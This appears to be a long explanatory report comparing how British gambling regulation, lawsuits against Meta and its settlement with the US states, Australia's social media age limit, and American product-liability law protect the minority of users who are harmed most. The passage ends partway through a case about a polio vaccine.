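Some people can afford to lose a great deal, so heavy spending does not always mean harm. Account records do not include severity scores, so researchers have to ask gamblers directly. Among regular British sports bettors in a multi-year survey, the 14.1% with a severity score of 3 or more accounted for 43.5% of the group's reported spending. That is about three times their share of the group, though more than half of the money came from people with lower scores. The figures depend on people's memory of what they spent, and regular sports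 bettors are not typical gamblers.

This concentration of revenue gives operators a conflict of interest. Suppose an operator has 100,000 customers and earns £100 million a year from them, two-thirds of it from the top 5%. Each of those 5,000 customers brings in about £13,000 a year, and each of the others about £350. Losing one heavy gambler costs the operator as much as losing nearly 40 ordinary customers. The operator has to look for harm among the customers who bring in the most money, and the more a safeguard reduces their gambling, the more revenue it loses.

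### The British safeguards

Britain uses both targeted and universal measures:

| Measure | Type | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Self-exclusion through GAMSTOP | Targeted | A gambler signs up |
| Customer interaction | Targeted, after monitoring of every account | The operator sees signs of harm |
| Financial vulnerability check | Targeted | Net deposits exceed £150 in 30 days |
| Financial risk assessment (planned) | Targeted | Net deposits exceed £1,000 in 24 hours or £3,000 in 90 days, with lower thresholds for under-25s |
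| Online slot stake limit | Universal | Every spin: £5 at most, or £2 for players aged 18 to 24 |
| Statutory levy | Universal, charged to operators | Every year: up to 1.1% of revenue |

GAMSTOP is a free national scheme that lets people block themselves from online gambling for months or years. Every online operator licensed in Britain has had to take part since 2020. Gamblers identify themselves, so nobody has to predict who is at risk, and a decision made in a calm moment still holds when the urge returns. But the scheme helps only people who recognise that they have a problem, and it does not cover unlicensed sites. Many people who register say they gamble less afterwards, but they had already decided to cut down, so their answers cannot show how much of the change is due to the scheme.

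Customer interaction is meant to reach people who do not come forward. Operators must monitor accounts for "markers of harm". *Financial risk assessments update*, by the Commission's director of major policy projects (Rhodes, 2026), mentions patterns of spending, time spent gambling and frequent changes of payment method. An operator that sees such signs may contact the customer, set a deposit limit, stop sending offers or close the account. The rules require automatic action when the signs are strong.

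How well this protection works depends on operators, which choose many of the thresholds and have a financial reason to set them high. In *Financial risk assessments pilot* (Rhodes, 2026), the Commission reports finding too many cases in which operators had not supported high-spending customers who may have been at financial risk. There is also little evidence on which interventions work. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Gambling Policy and Research Unit Synthesis Report* (2026), which sums up a research programme that began in 2021, describes the causes and prevention of gambling harm as still under-researched.

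### Financial checks

Financial checks look for money trouble, not addiction. In the vulnerability checks now in force, operators search public records for signs such as bankruptcy orders and unpaid court judgments. The planned risk assessments would go further, with a credit reference agency telling the operator whether a heavy spender has defaulted on debts, fallen badly behind on payments or entered a debt management plan. Neither check caps spending, but the operator would have to consider the result of a risk assessment together with everything else it knows about the customer.

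The Commission tested the assessments in a pilot with large operators. Rhodes reports that fewer than 3% of active accounts would need an assessment under the final thresholds. The agencies could carry out 97% of these assessments without asking the customer for documents, while the government had predicted 80%. Only about 1 account in 1,000 would need an assessment that the agencies could not carry out this way.

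In the pilot, heavy spenders were also two to four times as likely as comparable consumers to have a debt management plan, and two to five times as likely to have defaulted in the past year. These ratios do not show how many people were in financial difficulty, or that gambling caused the debts.

The pilot did not test whether the assessments protect anyone. No operator acted on a result, so there were no helped customers to compare with others. Different agencies could also reach different findings about the same person, according to Racing Post's *Inconsistent results continue to plague Gambling Commission frictionless checks pilot*. Rhodes replies that such differences most likely mean that one agency has underestimated a customer's difficulties or updated its records at a different time, and that operators' existing methods vary much more.

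In July 2026 the Gambling Commission decided to introduce financial risk assessments in stages. At first only the largest operators will have to carry them out, and only on customers whose net deposits exceed £5,000 in 24 hours, or £2,500 for groups such as under-25s. Fewer than 0.5% of customers spend more than £5,000. The Commission left the start date to be set later and promised not to punish operators in the early stages if they fail to act on a result (*Commission to introduce Financial Risk Assessments in staged approach*, 2026).

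Online operators have opposed the assessments almost unanimously, according to the law firm Irwin Mitchell's *Gambling Commission to Introduce Financial Risk Assessments for High-Spending Customers* (2026). In *Financial risk assessments in a changed world* (2026), another law firm, Mishcon de Reya, argued for a pause, citing higher taxes, the cost of compliance and the growth of the black market. Customers who dislike the checks may move to illegal sites, where they would have no protection. Rhodes answers that the assessments should reduce this risk, because many operators already demand bank statements and the new system would make most of those requests unnecessary.

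Even the final thresholds would miss many people. A 30-year-old could lose £230 a week for years without triggering an assessment. Some gamblers could easily afford that, but for others £230 is a month's food budget. The Commission accepts this gap because credit data are sensitive, and it expects operators to detect harm at lower spending through their other checks.

### Stake limits and the levy

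In April 2025 the government limited stakes on online slots to £5 a spin, and in May it set a lower limit of £2 for players aged 18 to 24. The rule applies to every player, so operators do not have to decide who is vulnerable. The lower limit is based on age, a simple risk marker that operators already have to verify.

A limit on the stake per spin slows a player's losses but does not cap them. British rules allow a new spin every 2.5 seconds, or 1,440 an hour. A player betting £5 a spin could stake £7,200 in an hour and would lose £360 on average if the game keeps 5% of stakes. At £2 a spin, the average loss would be £144.

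*UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record £17.5bn* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that online casino revenue, most of which comes from slots, rose 14.8% to £5.7 billion in 2025/26, the first financial year with the limits. Revenue might have risen faster without them, and researchers can't tell from the total whether the heaviest losses fell. To find out, they would need to compare individual accounts before and after the change, preferably those of 24-year-olds with those of 25-year-olds.

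The statutory levy replaced voluntary donations from the industry in April 2025. Online casinos and bookmakers pay 1.1% of their revenue, and most other operators pay less. Half of the money is for treatment, 30% for prevention and 20% for research. Researchers and clinics no longer depend on what operators choose to give. But the levy does little to change the conflict of interest, because an operator pays the same rate whether its revenue comes from many contented customers or a few desperate ones, and it keeps nearly 99p of every pound before other taxes.

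### Countries that limit every player

Some countries restrict how much anyone can lose or deposit. In 2016, Norsk Tipping, Norway's state-owned gambling company, capped each customer's total losses at 20,000 kroner (roughly £1,500) a month, with lower limits for some games and for its youngest customers. The company has a monopoly on most forms of gambling, so it can apply one limit across nearly all of a person's legal play.

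Since 2021, Germany has normally limited each player's deposits to €1,000 a month across all licensed online operators, though players who pass financial checks can get a higher limit. Because Germany has many private operators, it needs a central database to stop players who reach the limit at one company from moving to another. In Britain, people who join GAMSTOP are also protected across operators, but an operator assessing a customer's deposits sees only the money paid to its own sites.

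Such limits apply to everyone but affect few people. Most of the British betting accounts in GambleAware's figures recorded less than £200 of spending in a year, far below a limit of £1,500 a month. The limits therefore largely avoid Rose's prevention paradox, since most people give up almost nothing. But they also restrict wealthy customers who are in no danger, while a person on a low income could still lose far more than they can afford.

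It is hard to tell how much harm the limits prevent. Norway also restricts gambling advertising and blocks payments to foreign sites, so any change in problem gambling there could have several causes. Heavy gamblers who reach a limit may turn to unlicensed sites, which the official data do not cover. Forrest and McHale warned that hard limits could pose "an existential threat to regulated operators" if they removed much of the revenue or drove big spenders to unregulated sites. If limits would remove that much revenue, the industry depends heavily on losses that a government might reasonably want to prevent.

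### Does most gambling harm fall on lower-risk players?

The choice between targeted and universal measures depends partly on where the harm falls. In a 2016 study of the Australian state of Victoria, Matthew Browne and colleagues estimated how much gambling reduced people's quality of life at each level of the severity index, then multiplied this by the number of people at that level. Low-risk gamblers bore about half of the total harm, moderate-risk gamblers about a third and problem gamblers only about 15%. This finding strongly supported universal measures.

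The Australian psychologists Paul Delfabbro and Daniel King disputed this reasoning. They argued that many of the harms reported by low-risk gamblers are minor, such as having less money for other entertainment or regretting a bet. Every hobby leaves less money for other things, and that is not necessarily harm. If researchers count such experiences as harm, those of the many low-risk gamblers can outweigh a much smaller number of bankruptcies and broken marriages in the total.

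In Britain, the share of gamblers counted as harmed depends heavily on how harm is defined. In the Gambling Commission's latest survey, 6.4% of past-year gamblers had cut spending on everyday items at least occasionally because of gambling, and 5.9% had lied to their family about it. Only 2.7% had experienced a severe consequence, most often the breakdown of a relationship. Severity scores do not fully capture these harms. When the Commission tested its questions about consequences, the answers helped to predict people's mental wellbeing even after accounting for their scores. The Commission also found a mismatch between scores and consequences, which led it to investigate whether some people are more susceptible to harm at lower scores.

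The choice of survey also affects whether most harm appears to fall outside the top band, which covers scores of 8 or more. In the Commission's survey, 11.3% of adults scored between 1 and 7, nearly five times as many as scored in the top band. This group would bear most of the harm if its average member suffered more than about a fifth as much as the average person in the top band. In the 2018 Health Survey for England, the ratio was about 12 to 1, so about a twelfth as much would be enough. The industry prefers the Health Survey, which finds fewer problem gamblers, but that survey makes it easier to argue that most harm falls outside the top band.

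Lower-risk gamblers probably account for most of the mild harm because there are so many of them. The case that they also account for most of the severe harm, such as the loss of a home or a marriage, is much weaker, and a total that combines mild and severe harms doesn't show who suffers the severe ones. A regulator could reasonably use universal measures against small losses and still put most of its effort into finding people close to ruin.

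People also move between bands, so a measure that reaches only the top band would come too late for someone who scores 5 this year and 12 next year after losing a job.

### Can a harmed gambler sue?

The Commission can punish an operator that breaks its code, but this does not compensate the gambler. Under section 24(8) of the Gambling Act, a breach of the code does not by itself make an operator liable to a civil claim. A gambler who wants compensation usually has to prove negligence, which means showing that the operator owed a duty of care and broke it, and that the breach caused the loss.

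Graham Calvert, a greyhound trainer who lost about £2 million, sued his bookmaker in *Calvert v William Hill* (2008). William Hill had agreed to his request to bar him from telephone betting for six months, but its staff failed to carry out the exclusion. The High Court held that bookmakers owe no general duty to protect problem gamblers from themselves, but that William Hill had taken on a limited duty when it agreed to exclude Calvert, and had broken it. Calvert still lost the case because the judge found that he would probably have ruined himself by betting elsewhere. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision.

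Lee Gibson had no such promise to rely on. He owned many rental houses and lost £1,480,728 on the betting exchange Betfair between 2009 and 2019. Psychiatrists for both sides agreed at the trial that he had had a gambling disorder since at least 2015. Betfair had suspended his account several times while it checked the source of his money under anti-money-laundering rules, and it knew that he was selling and remortgaging properties. His manager in Betfair's VIP programme knew his betting in detail. In 2018, when his losses had reached about £1 million, the manager asked whether he was comfortable with his spending, and he said he was.

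The trial judge found that Betfair neither knew nor ought to have known that Gibson was a problem gambler. Gibson had hidden the problem, misled Betfair and given it evidence that he could afford his losses. The judge also held that Betfair owed him no relevant duty of care and that he, like Calvert, would have gambled elsewhere.

The Court of Appeal dismissed Gibson's appeal in December 2025. It upheld the finding about what Betfair knew, which was enough to defeat the claim. It also rejected his argument that a breach of the licence would make his bets void, because that would let any losing gambler, vulnerable or not, avoid paying.

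The law firm CMS takes the result to mean that *Calvert* remains good law and operators owe customers no general duty of care. That is the current position, but the Court of Appeal did not endorse it in Gibson's case. It expressly declined to rule on the duty of care or causation, which it thought should be left to a case whose facts raised them.

A future claimant might find it easier to prove causation. Both men lost at trial partly because they could have taken their money to another bookmaker. Today a gambler who joins GAMSTOP is barred from every licensed online operator, so an operator that let the gambler back in would find it harder to argue that the same losses would have happened elsewhere.

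Identifying problem gamblers may remain the larger obstacle. The planned financial risk assessments might not have revealed Gibson's problem, because they look for debts and defaults, and he appeared to be rich. His betting records might have revealed it, but the trial judge found that identifying a problem gambler from data alone would have been very difficult at the time. The Court of Appeal said that whether data analysis can do this today is "a different issue".

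## What have the social media cases settled, and what have they left open?

Social media companies, like online bookmakers, record almost everything a customer does. Bookmakers can see from their records how much money each customer has lost, but social media companies see hours, clicks and messages, which may or may not have harmed anyone. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does to teenagers, but in 2026 two American juries found against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and the company settled with most of the states.

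### How a small average can hide serious harm

Surveys usually compare the time teenagers spend online with how they rate their own wellbeing. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed three surveys from Britain and the United States, covering more than 350,000 adolescents in total. Use of digital technology, which includes more than social media, explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing. In *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* (2026), Bilston, Brown and colleagues note that reviews of reviews have found only small associations between social media use and adolescents' mental health.

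The share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, so 0.4% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. If half of teenagers were heavy users and half light users, the average wellbeing of the two groups would differ by about an eighth of a standard deviation, or about 2 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 15.

Suppose heavy use caused the whole difference. Very different things could still be happening to the heavy users:

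| What happens to 1,000 heavy users | Average change | Users who lose 40 points |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 lose 2 points | −2 | 0 |
| 50 lose 40 points and 950 do not change | −2 | 50 |
| 50 lose 40 points, 500 gain 4 points and 450 do not change | 0 | 50 |

A loss of 2 points is barely noticeable, while a loss of 40 would take an average teenager close to the bottom of the scale. In the last row, small benefits to many users cancel out severe harm to a few, so a survey that reported only the average would show no effect.

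A near-zero average is therefore weak evidence that a product is safe for everyone. But it isn't evidence that the product harms a minority, since a product that harms nobody could produce the same average. To distinguish the two cases, researchers can compare the shares of heavy and light users who are seriously ill. If 6% of heavy users and 5% of light users were severely depressed, a survey of 1,000 people in each group could easily miss the difference. A survey of 10,000 in each group would probably detect it, but could not show whether heavy use led to depression or the reverse.

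Researchers can also follow the same people over time. For *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent* (2020), Ine Beyens, Loes Pouwels and colleagues asked 63 Dutch teenagers about their mood and social media use six times a day for a week. After passive use, such as scrolling through other people's posts, 46% tended to feel better, 44% felt no different and 10% felt worse.

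Only about six teenagers felt worse, and a dip in mood is much less serious than an illness. Still, the study supports the view that effects differ between individuals. Lim, Cheng and Lim (2026) similarly found in a wider review, *Adolescent Mental Health in the Age of Social Media*, that the evidence does not fit a simple screen-time model and that risk depends more on a teenager's vulnerability, harmful content and compulsive use.

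### What Meta's own researchers found

In *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use* (2019), Justin Cheng, Moira Burke and Elena Goetz Davis, who worked at Meta, combined a survey of 20,000 Facebook users with records of their activity on the site. They counted use as problematic if people blamed Facebook for serious trouble with sleep, work or relationships and also felt preoccupied with the site or unable to control their use of it. They estimated that at most 3.1% of American users had problematic use.

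In 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* reported a much higher figure from internal documents. About 1 in 8 users surveyed said that compulsive use of social media affected their sleep, work, parenting or relationships. The newspaper calculated that this would amount to more than 360 million people across Facebook.

The fourfold gap shows that the result depended heavily on the method, as it did in the British gambling surveys. Both of Meta's figures describe prevalence and rely on people's own explanations for their troubles. Someone who blames Facebook for lost sleep might otherwise have stayed up watching television. So the figures cannot show how much harm the product caused, but they do show that Meta knew many users believed it was harming them.

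The 2019 study also found that people with problematic use were more likely to be young and male, to use Facebook at night and to have been through a major life event such as a break-up. Some of those risk factors last only a few weeks, and adults have them too.

### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and by Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in harming Kaley, a 20-year-old woman who said that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health problems. The jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million to punish the companies, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, had settled before the trial.

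The trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed its notice of appeal in July, and YouTube followed about a week later, as ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports.

Meta's main defence is that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". But California law allows a harm to have several substantial factors, each of which only has to be more than remote or trivial, so the jury did not have to link the harm to one app. The small averages in the surveys do not contradict the verdict, since averages are weak evidence about any one person. Meta's argument still has some force, because nobody can observe how Kaley would have fared without Instagram and YouTube, and a jury that hears one harmed user's story learns nothing about users who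 had similar childhoods online and stayed well.

The appeal may depend on a different issue, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects online companies from liability for what other people post. Kaley's lawyers therefore concentrated on design features, such as autoplay and endless feeds. The companies can answer that an endless feed of dull posts would keep nobody awake, so any harm comes from the content. The lawyers' best reply is that the same posts would have done less harm in a feed with a stopping point, and that the company alone decided to leave it out. ABC News reports that the defendants repeatedly objected during the five-week trial that questions were about content rather than design.

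The jury verdict does not bind other courts, although it could influence thousands of similar lawsuits. It also leaves open how far product-liability law requires a company to go to protect an unusually sensitive user.

### The New Mexico verdict

One day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in Santa Fe found Meta liable for 75,000 violations of New Mexico's consumer protection law, with a penalty of $375 million, or $5,000 per violation. In August a judge ruled that Meta had also created a public nuisance, comparable to air pollution, and ordered it to pay another $567 million into a fund to reduce the harm to young people, according to Gioino (2026), in *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*. Meta has said it disagrees with the jury's verdict and will appeal.

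States have an easier task than individual users because they can punish a company for misleading the public without proving that its product made a particular child ill. Public nuisance law also suits a harm that is hard to trace in individuals, since it treats the damage as a burden on the whole community. State suits against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, follow the same pattern. But such cases can end in a very large payment without anyone establishing how many users the product harmed or which features were responsible.

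### The agreement between Meta and the states

A coalition of states sued Meta in federal court in October 2023. In the *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), which the state attorneys general filed with Meta, the states repeat their allegations that Meta misled the public about the dangers of its platforms and collected data from children under 13 in violation of federal law. Meta replies that it always acted reasonably and lawfully. Four of the states had just begun a trial in Oakland, California, when the two sides settled. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers entered the consent judgment, a settlement that a court can enforce, on 26 August 2026. The judgment covers 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia.

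By default, users aged 13 to 17 will get two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, and the apps will block them from midnight to 6 am. Only a supervising parent can relax these limits. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that messages and videos of at least 22 minutes do not count towards the two hours, and that teenagers can keep messaging during the night block. Meta must try to link a teenager's accounts and apply one limit to them all.

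Meta must also interrupt teenagers after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day, hide the number of likes by default and mute most notifications at night and during school hours. Teenagers will be able to choose a chronological feed of accounts they follow. Kaley's lawyers singled out two features, autoplay and infinite scroll. Autoplay stays on unless a teenager or parent switches it off. Meta can keep infinite scroll because the agreement does not deal with it, as Jennifer King of Stanford University points out in Bansal and Hendrix (2026), *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*.

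To apply these rules, Meta must sort users into under-13s, teenagers and adults within a year. If it licenses a commercial method of estimating age, that method may mistake no more than 3% of users aged 13 to 15 and 10% of those aged 16 and 17 for adults. Teenagers mistaken for adults could escape the limits. Meta may instead use its own method, with error targets for the two age groups of 7% and 14% after one year, and 5% and 10% after two. If it has not assessed a new user's age within 14 days, it must treat that person as a teenager.

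### Who checks whether it works?

An independent auditor will monitor Meta for five years, with access to its staff, systems, raw data and internal documents. This is much more access than a regulator usually has to a social media company, and it partly answers the objection that Meta has been assessing itself. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding.

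The public will probably not see the audit reports. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states apparently have to keep them confidential, so parents will not be able to judge the platforms' safety for themselves. Outside researchers will not be able to check the findings either. The FDA, by contrast, publishes reports of suspected side effects and holds public meetings about disputed drugs.

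What the auditor measures also matters. Meta must supply data on how well the interruptions work for teenagers who average more than 60 or 90 minutes a day. Those data could show teenagers spending less time on the apps even if none of them became healthier. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta director who testified for the states, wants someone independent to measure the harm young people experience.

### Payments that depend on rivals

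Some of the terms depend on whether Snap, TikTok and YouTube accept equivalent duties, through a settlement, a new law or voluntary compliance that an auditor has certified:

| | Initial terms | If all three rivals accept equivalent duties |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | 2 hours on Facebook and Instagram combined | 1 hour on each app and 2 hours combined |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 am | 10 pm to 7 am |
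| Meta's payments over ten years | About $12.2 billion | Up to about $17.2 billion |

The extra payments also require the most profitable rivals to accept financial obligations comparable to Meta's. PPC Land calculated these totals by adding up the payments in the agreement's exhibits. Meta puts the maximum at about $18 billion.

Meta (2026) argues that the protections will be fully effective only if TikTok and YouTube adopt them too. This is partly true, since a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok. Wider adoption would also benefit Meta, which would otherwise lose teenage users to competitors without the same limits. Meta seems willing to pay about $5 billion more to avoid that disadvantage. The states now have a financial reason to pursue Meta's rivals.

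If the rivals refuse to accept equivalent duties, the initial limits expire after five years, although Meta will keep paying for ten. If a new app with at least 5 million American teenage users becomes popular enough, it must also accept equivalent duties before the stricter terms can apply. AI chatbots do not count, so the time teenagers spend talking to them, even after midnight, does not affect the arrangement.

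The guaranteed payments to the states come to about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion, according to Ortutay and Chan (2026) in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. Fairplay, a child advocacy group, doubts that this is enough to change the company's behaviour. The limits themselves may cost Meta more, since it earns money from the time people spend on its apps and now has to restrain some of its most active users.

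### What the agreement leaves undecided

Meta admitted nothing in the agreement, which states that it does not set a standard of care. Other courts generally cannot use the agreement as evidence, and individuals and school districts can continue their own lawsuits. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay argues that, by asking a court to approve these changes, Meta conceded that law enforcers can regulate platform design. Her argument goes too far legally, but other companies will now find it harder to claim that such limits are technically impossible.

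The constitutional question also remains open. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) reports the criticism that some of the changes would violate the First Amendment's protection of speech if a legislature imposed them. Meta can give up its own rights in a settlement, but the teenagers who lose access at midnight also have rights and did not sign it. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that banned the sale of violent video games to minors.

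Defenders of the limits can reply that a time limit applies whatever a teenager is reading or watching, and that courts accept such rules more readily than bans on particular content. The agreement also leaves private messages available and lets parents relax the rules. These are good arguments for the time limits, but they are weaker for the ban on filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, which singles out one kind of image.

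Age checks raise a separate problem because they also affect adults. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Gioino that the agreement will subject all users to invasive checks and limit all children's access regardless of their individual needs. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites. But states may already keep pornography from minors, while most of what appears on Instagram is lawful for a 15-year-old. The agreement reduces the privacy risk by requiring Meta to delete data collected only for age checks once it no longer needs them, but Meta still has to check adults to find the teenagers.

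Calvert notes that other critics call the deal "regulatory capture via litigation", meaning that Meta has helped to write rules for competitors that took no part in the case. Google and TikTok are free to refuse and defend themselves in court, but Calvert thinks the threat of a lawsuit may give them a reason to accept, at a cost of about $5.3 billion each.

### Age as a stand-in for vulnerability

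The agreement uses age to decide who gets protection. It covers all teenagers, whether or not they are in distress, so it is universal within that group but targeted across all users, with age as a very rough test of who is at risk.

Suppose a platform has 100 million users, of whom 10 million are teenagers. If 5% of the teenagers and 2% of the adults are at risk of serious harm, there are 500,000 at-risk teenagers and 1.8 million at-risk adults. Limits for teenagers would cover only 22% of the at-risk users, while restricting 9.5 million teenagers who are not at risk. Because adults outnumber teenagers nine to one, teenagers would have to be nine times as likely as adults to be at risk to make up half of the at-risk group.

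The burden on the other teenagers is smaller than it appears from these numbers. A teenager who normally spends 40 minutes a day on Instagram will never reach the daily limit, just as most Norwegian gamblers never reach the national cap on losses. The limit affects heavy users, who may be more likely to need it. But time is an imperfect guide to danger. A depressed 14-year-old can see a lot of material about self-harm in half an hour, while another teenager may spend three hours happily watching football.

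Rules based on age have practical advantages. A company can estimate a user's age without asking about mental health, and the rules do not single out a troubled user in front of friends. Most people also accept that the state may protect children from risks that adults are free to take. Britain relied on the same reasoning when it set a lower stake limit on online slots for players under 25.

The agreement's weakness is that its default limits stop at 18, although psychosis often begins between the late teens and the mid-20s. A 30-year-old who can't stop scrolling after a divorce gets no protection, even though Meta's study linked problematic use to such events. No one has shown that serious harm from social media is nearly as concentrated among under-18s as abacavir reactions are among carriers of the gene variant.

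### Australia's minimum age

Australia has gone further, requiring ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from holding accounts since 10 December 2025. Companies that fail to comply risk fines of up to A$50 million, according to *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026), an editorial in eClinicalMedicine. The editorial cites a study for the Australian government in which about 70% of social media users aged 10 to 15 had seen harmful content. That figure measures exposure and does not show how many of them the content made ill.

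*Early days, early insights* (2026), a report by the country's online safety regulator, eSafety, gave the first official results, covering the first three months. It found that the share of under-16s with an account had fallen from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share who used social media at all, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%, according to CADE's *eSafety finds early decline in under-16 social media account ownership*. These figures come from 803 children aged 10 to 15. Half of those who still had accounts said nobody had asked their age.

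A smaller study by the University of Newcastle in Australia followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that more than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms three months after the law took effect. Between 15% and 19% of the adolescents said they had used a fake account, and between 9% and 29% said they had used someone else's. Daily use did not change among 12- and 13-year-olds and fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds, but rose among those over 16. If use would otherwise have risen among the younger teenagers too, the law may have had a somewhat larger effect than the before-and-after figures suggest.

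Company figures need similar care. Meta said Australia's social media ban affected 1.5 million teen accounts in the first year (iTnews, *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*). But one child can have several accounts, and can keep watching after losing them all.

iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026) reports that the government has defended the law by comparing it to a minimum drinking age. The comparison is fair in one respect, because a drinking age can be worth having even though many teenagers break it. But a child who watches videos without an account, or on a friend's, may lose safeguards that depend on the company knowing who is using the app. Parents may also know less about what the child is doing. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study: Most Australian Teens Still on Social Media* reports that parents' awareness of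 their children's habits fell after the ban.

The results so far describe accounts and habits, and the effect on mental health will take longer to measure. eSafety plans to follow more than 4,000 children and their families for two years. *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes another study that will survey young adolescents four times. If the law greatly helped a few vulnerable children and did little for the rest, the average change in wellbeing could again be close to zero. The researchers would then need to report how many children became seriously ill or recovered, and may need a larger sample to detect a difference.

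## When must a maker protect an unusually sensitive user?

An age limit protects a group that lawmakers chose in advance. Courts usually decide whether a maker owed someone protection after its product has hurt that person. American judges worked out many of their answers in cases about allergies, because a product can cause severe allergic reactions in a few people and be safe for everyone else.

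American courts often start from the Restatements of Torts, summaries of American case law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. The Restatements do not bind courts, but many courts adopt their wording. Under the Restatements, a product can be defective because of a manufacturing mistake, an unsafe design or an inadequate warning. Unusually sensitive users can seldom claim a manufacturing mistake, because the product that hurt them was usually made as intended.

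### The allergic-user rule

Comment j to section 402A of the Second Restatement (1965) does not require a seller to warn about common allergies, such as those to eggs or strawberries, because people who have them usually know. But the seller must warn about an ingredient if "a substantial number of the population" are allergic to it and consumers generally do not know of the danger or would not expect to find the ingredient in the product. The duty applies only if the seller knows of the ingredient and the danger, or would know with reasonable skill and foresight. Comment k to section 2 of the Third Restatement's volume on products liability (1998) likewise requires a warning when "a substantial number of persons" are allergic and consumers generally do not know of the danger or the ingredient's presence.

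In *Livingston v. Marie Callenders, Inc* (1999), the California Court of Appeal applied comment j to a restaurant's vegetable soup. David Livingston, who had asthma, said that a waitress had assured him the soup contained no monosodium glutamate (MSG), a flavour enhancer. The soup did contain MSG, and he alleged that it caused respiratory arrest, cardiac arrest and brain damage. The trial judge dismissed his strict liability claim because there was nothing wrong with the soup, and a jury found that the restaurant had not been negligent. The appeal court ordered a new trial on the failure to warn, but left open whether restaurants must warn about MSG, because a jury first had to consider whether enough people react to it and how well known the danger is.

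The jury's finding on negligence did not end the case, because California treats negligence and strict liability claims differently. A company can defend itself against a negligence claim by arguing that a reasonable maker would not have given a warning. That argument fails in strict liability if scientists knew of the risk, or could have known of it, when the company sold the product.

Comment j refers to ingredients and allergies, but a court could extend its rule to people with a psychiatric vulnerability. The Livingston court quoted a federal appeals court that called allergies "the classic example" of unusual susceptibility to injury, which suggests that there are other examples.

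### How many people are "substantial"?

Neither Restatement specifies how many users must be sensitive before a maker has to protect them. In *Green v. Smith & Nephew AHP, Inc* (2001), Linda Green, a hospital worker who wore up to 40 pairs of latex gloves a shift, had developed a severe latex allergy and asthma. The manufacturer argued that the gloves were safe for most people, so the defect lay in the allergic consumer. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected this argument and upheld an award of $1 million. It held that no rule of law bars claims over rare reactions. Such claims usually fail because the injured person cannot show that the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect.

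The court reviewed earlier decisions, which give a rough idea of the range:

| Product | Frequency of the reaction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-dandruff shampoo | 3 verified cases in 225 million units sold | Consumer lost |
| Hair relaxer | 4 complaints in 7 million applications | Consumer lost |
| Fingernail glue | 1 report in more than 1 million units sold | Consumer lost |
| Raw oysters (bacterial infection) | 0.6 to 1.9 per 100,000 people | Consumer lost |
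| Isocyanates (industrial chemicals) | 5% of exposed people in one case, 7% in another | Enough for a jury to find for the consumer |
| Latex gloves | 5% to 17% of health workers | Consumer won |

None of these cases involves a rate between about 2 in 100,000 and 5 in 100, so they give little guidance on a harm that affects 1 user in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. The figures also measure different things. One person may buy many bottles of shampoo, so the rate per bottle understates the risk per user.

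The shampoo figure comes from *Mountain v. Procter and Gamble Company* (1970), in which a federal district court in Wisconsin found that Head and Shoulders had caused a severe allergic reaction. Users had made 630 complaints, but the company's own checks, which the judge accepted as accurate, confirmed only three allergies, including Mrs Mountain's. He held that the company had no duty to warn, partly because warnings about such remote risks would make all warnings less effective.

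The result can also depend on which group the court counts, because a harm that is rare among all users may be common in one recognisable group. Latex allergy was uncommon in the general population, but the ordinary users of latex gloves were health workers. In *Kaempfe v. Lehn & Fink*, the court similarly recognised a possible duty to warn when an ingredient endangers "an identifiable class of an appreciable number of prospective customers".

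### When severity makes up for rarity

Glynn Davis was 39 and in good health when he took an oral polio vaccine at a public clinic in Montana in March 1963. Within 30 days he had symptoms of polio, which left him paralysed from the waist down. Six months before the clinic, the US Surgeon General had reported that this type of vaccine appeared to cause fewer than one case of polio per million doses, mostly in adults. The manufacturer, Wyeth, packed a warning with each 100-dose bottle, but the pharmacist who ran the clinic did not read it. The posters promoting the clinic did not mention any risk.

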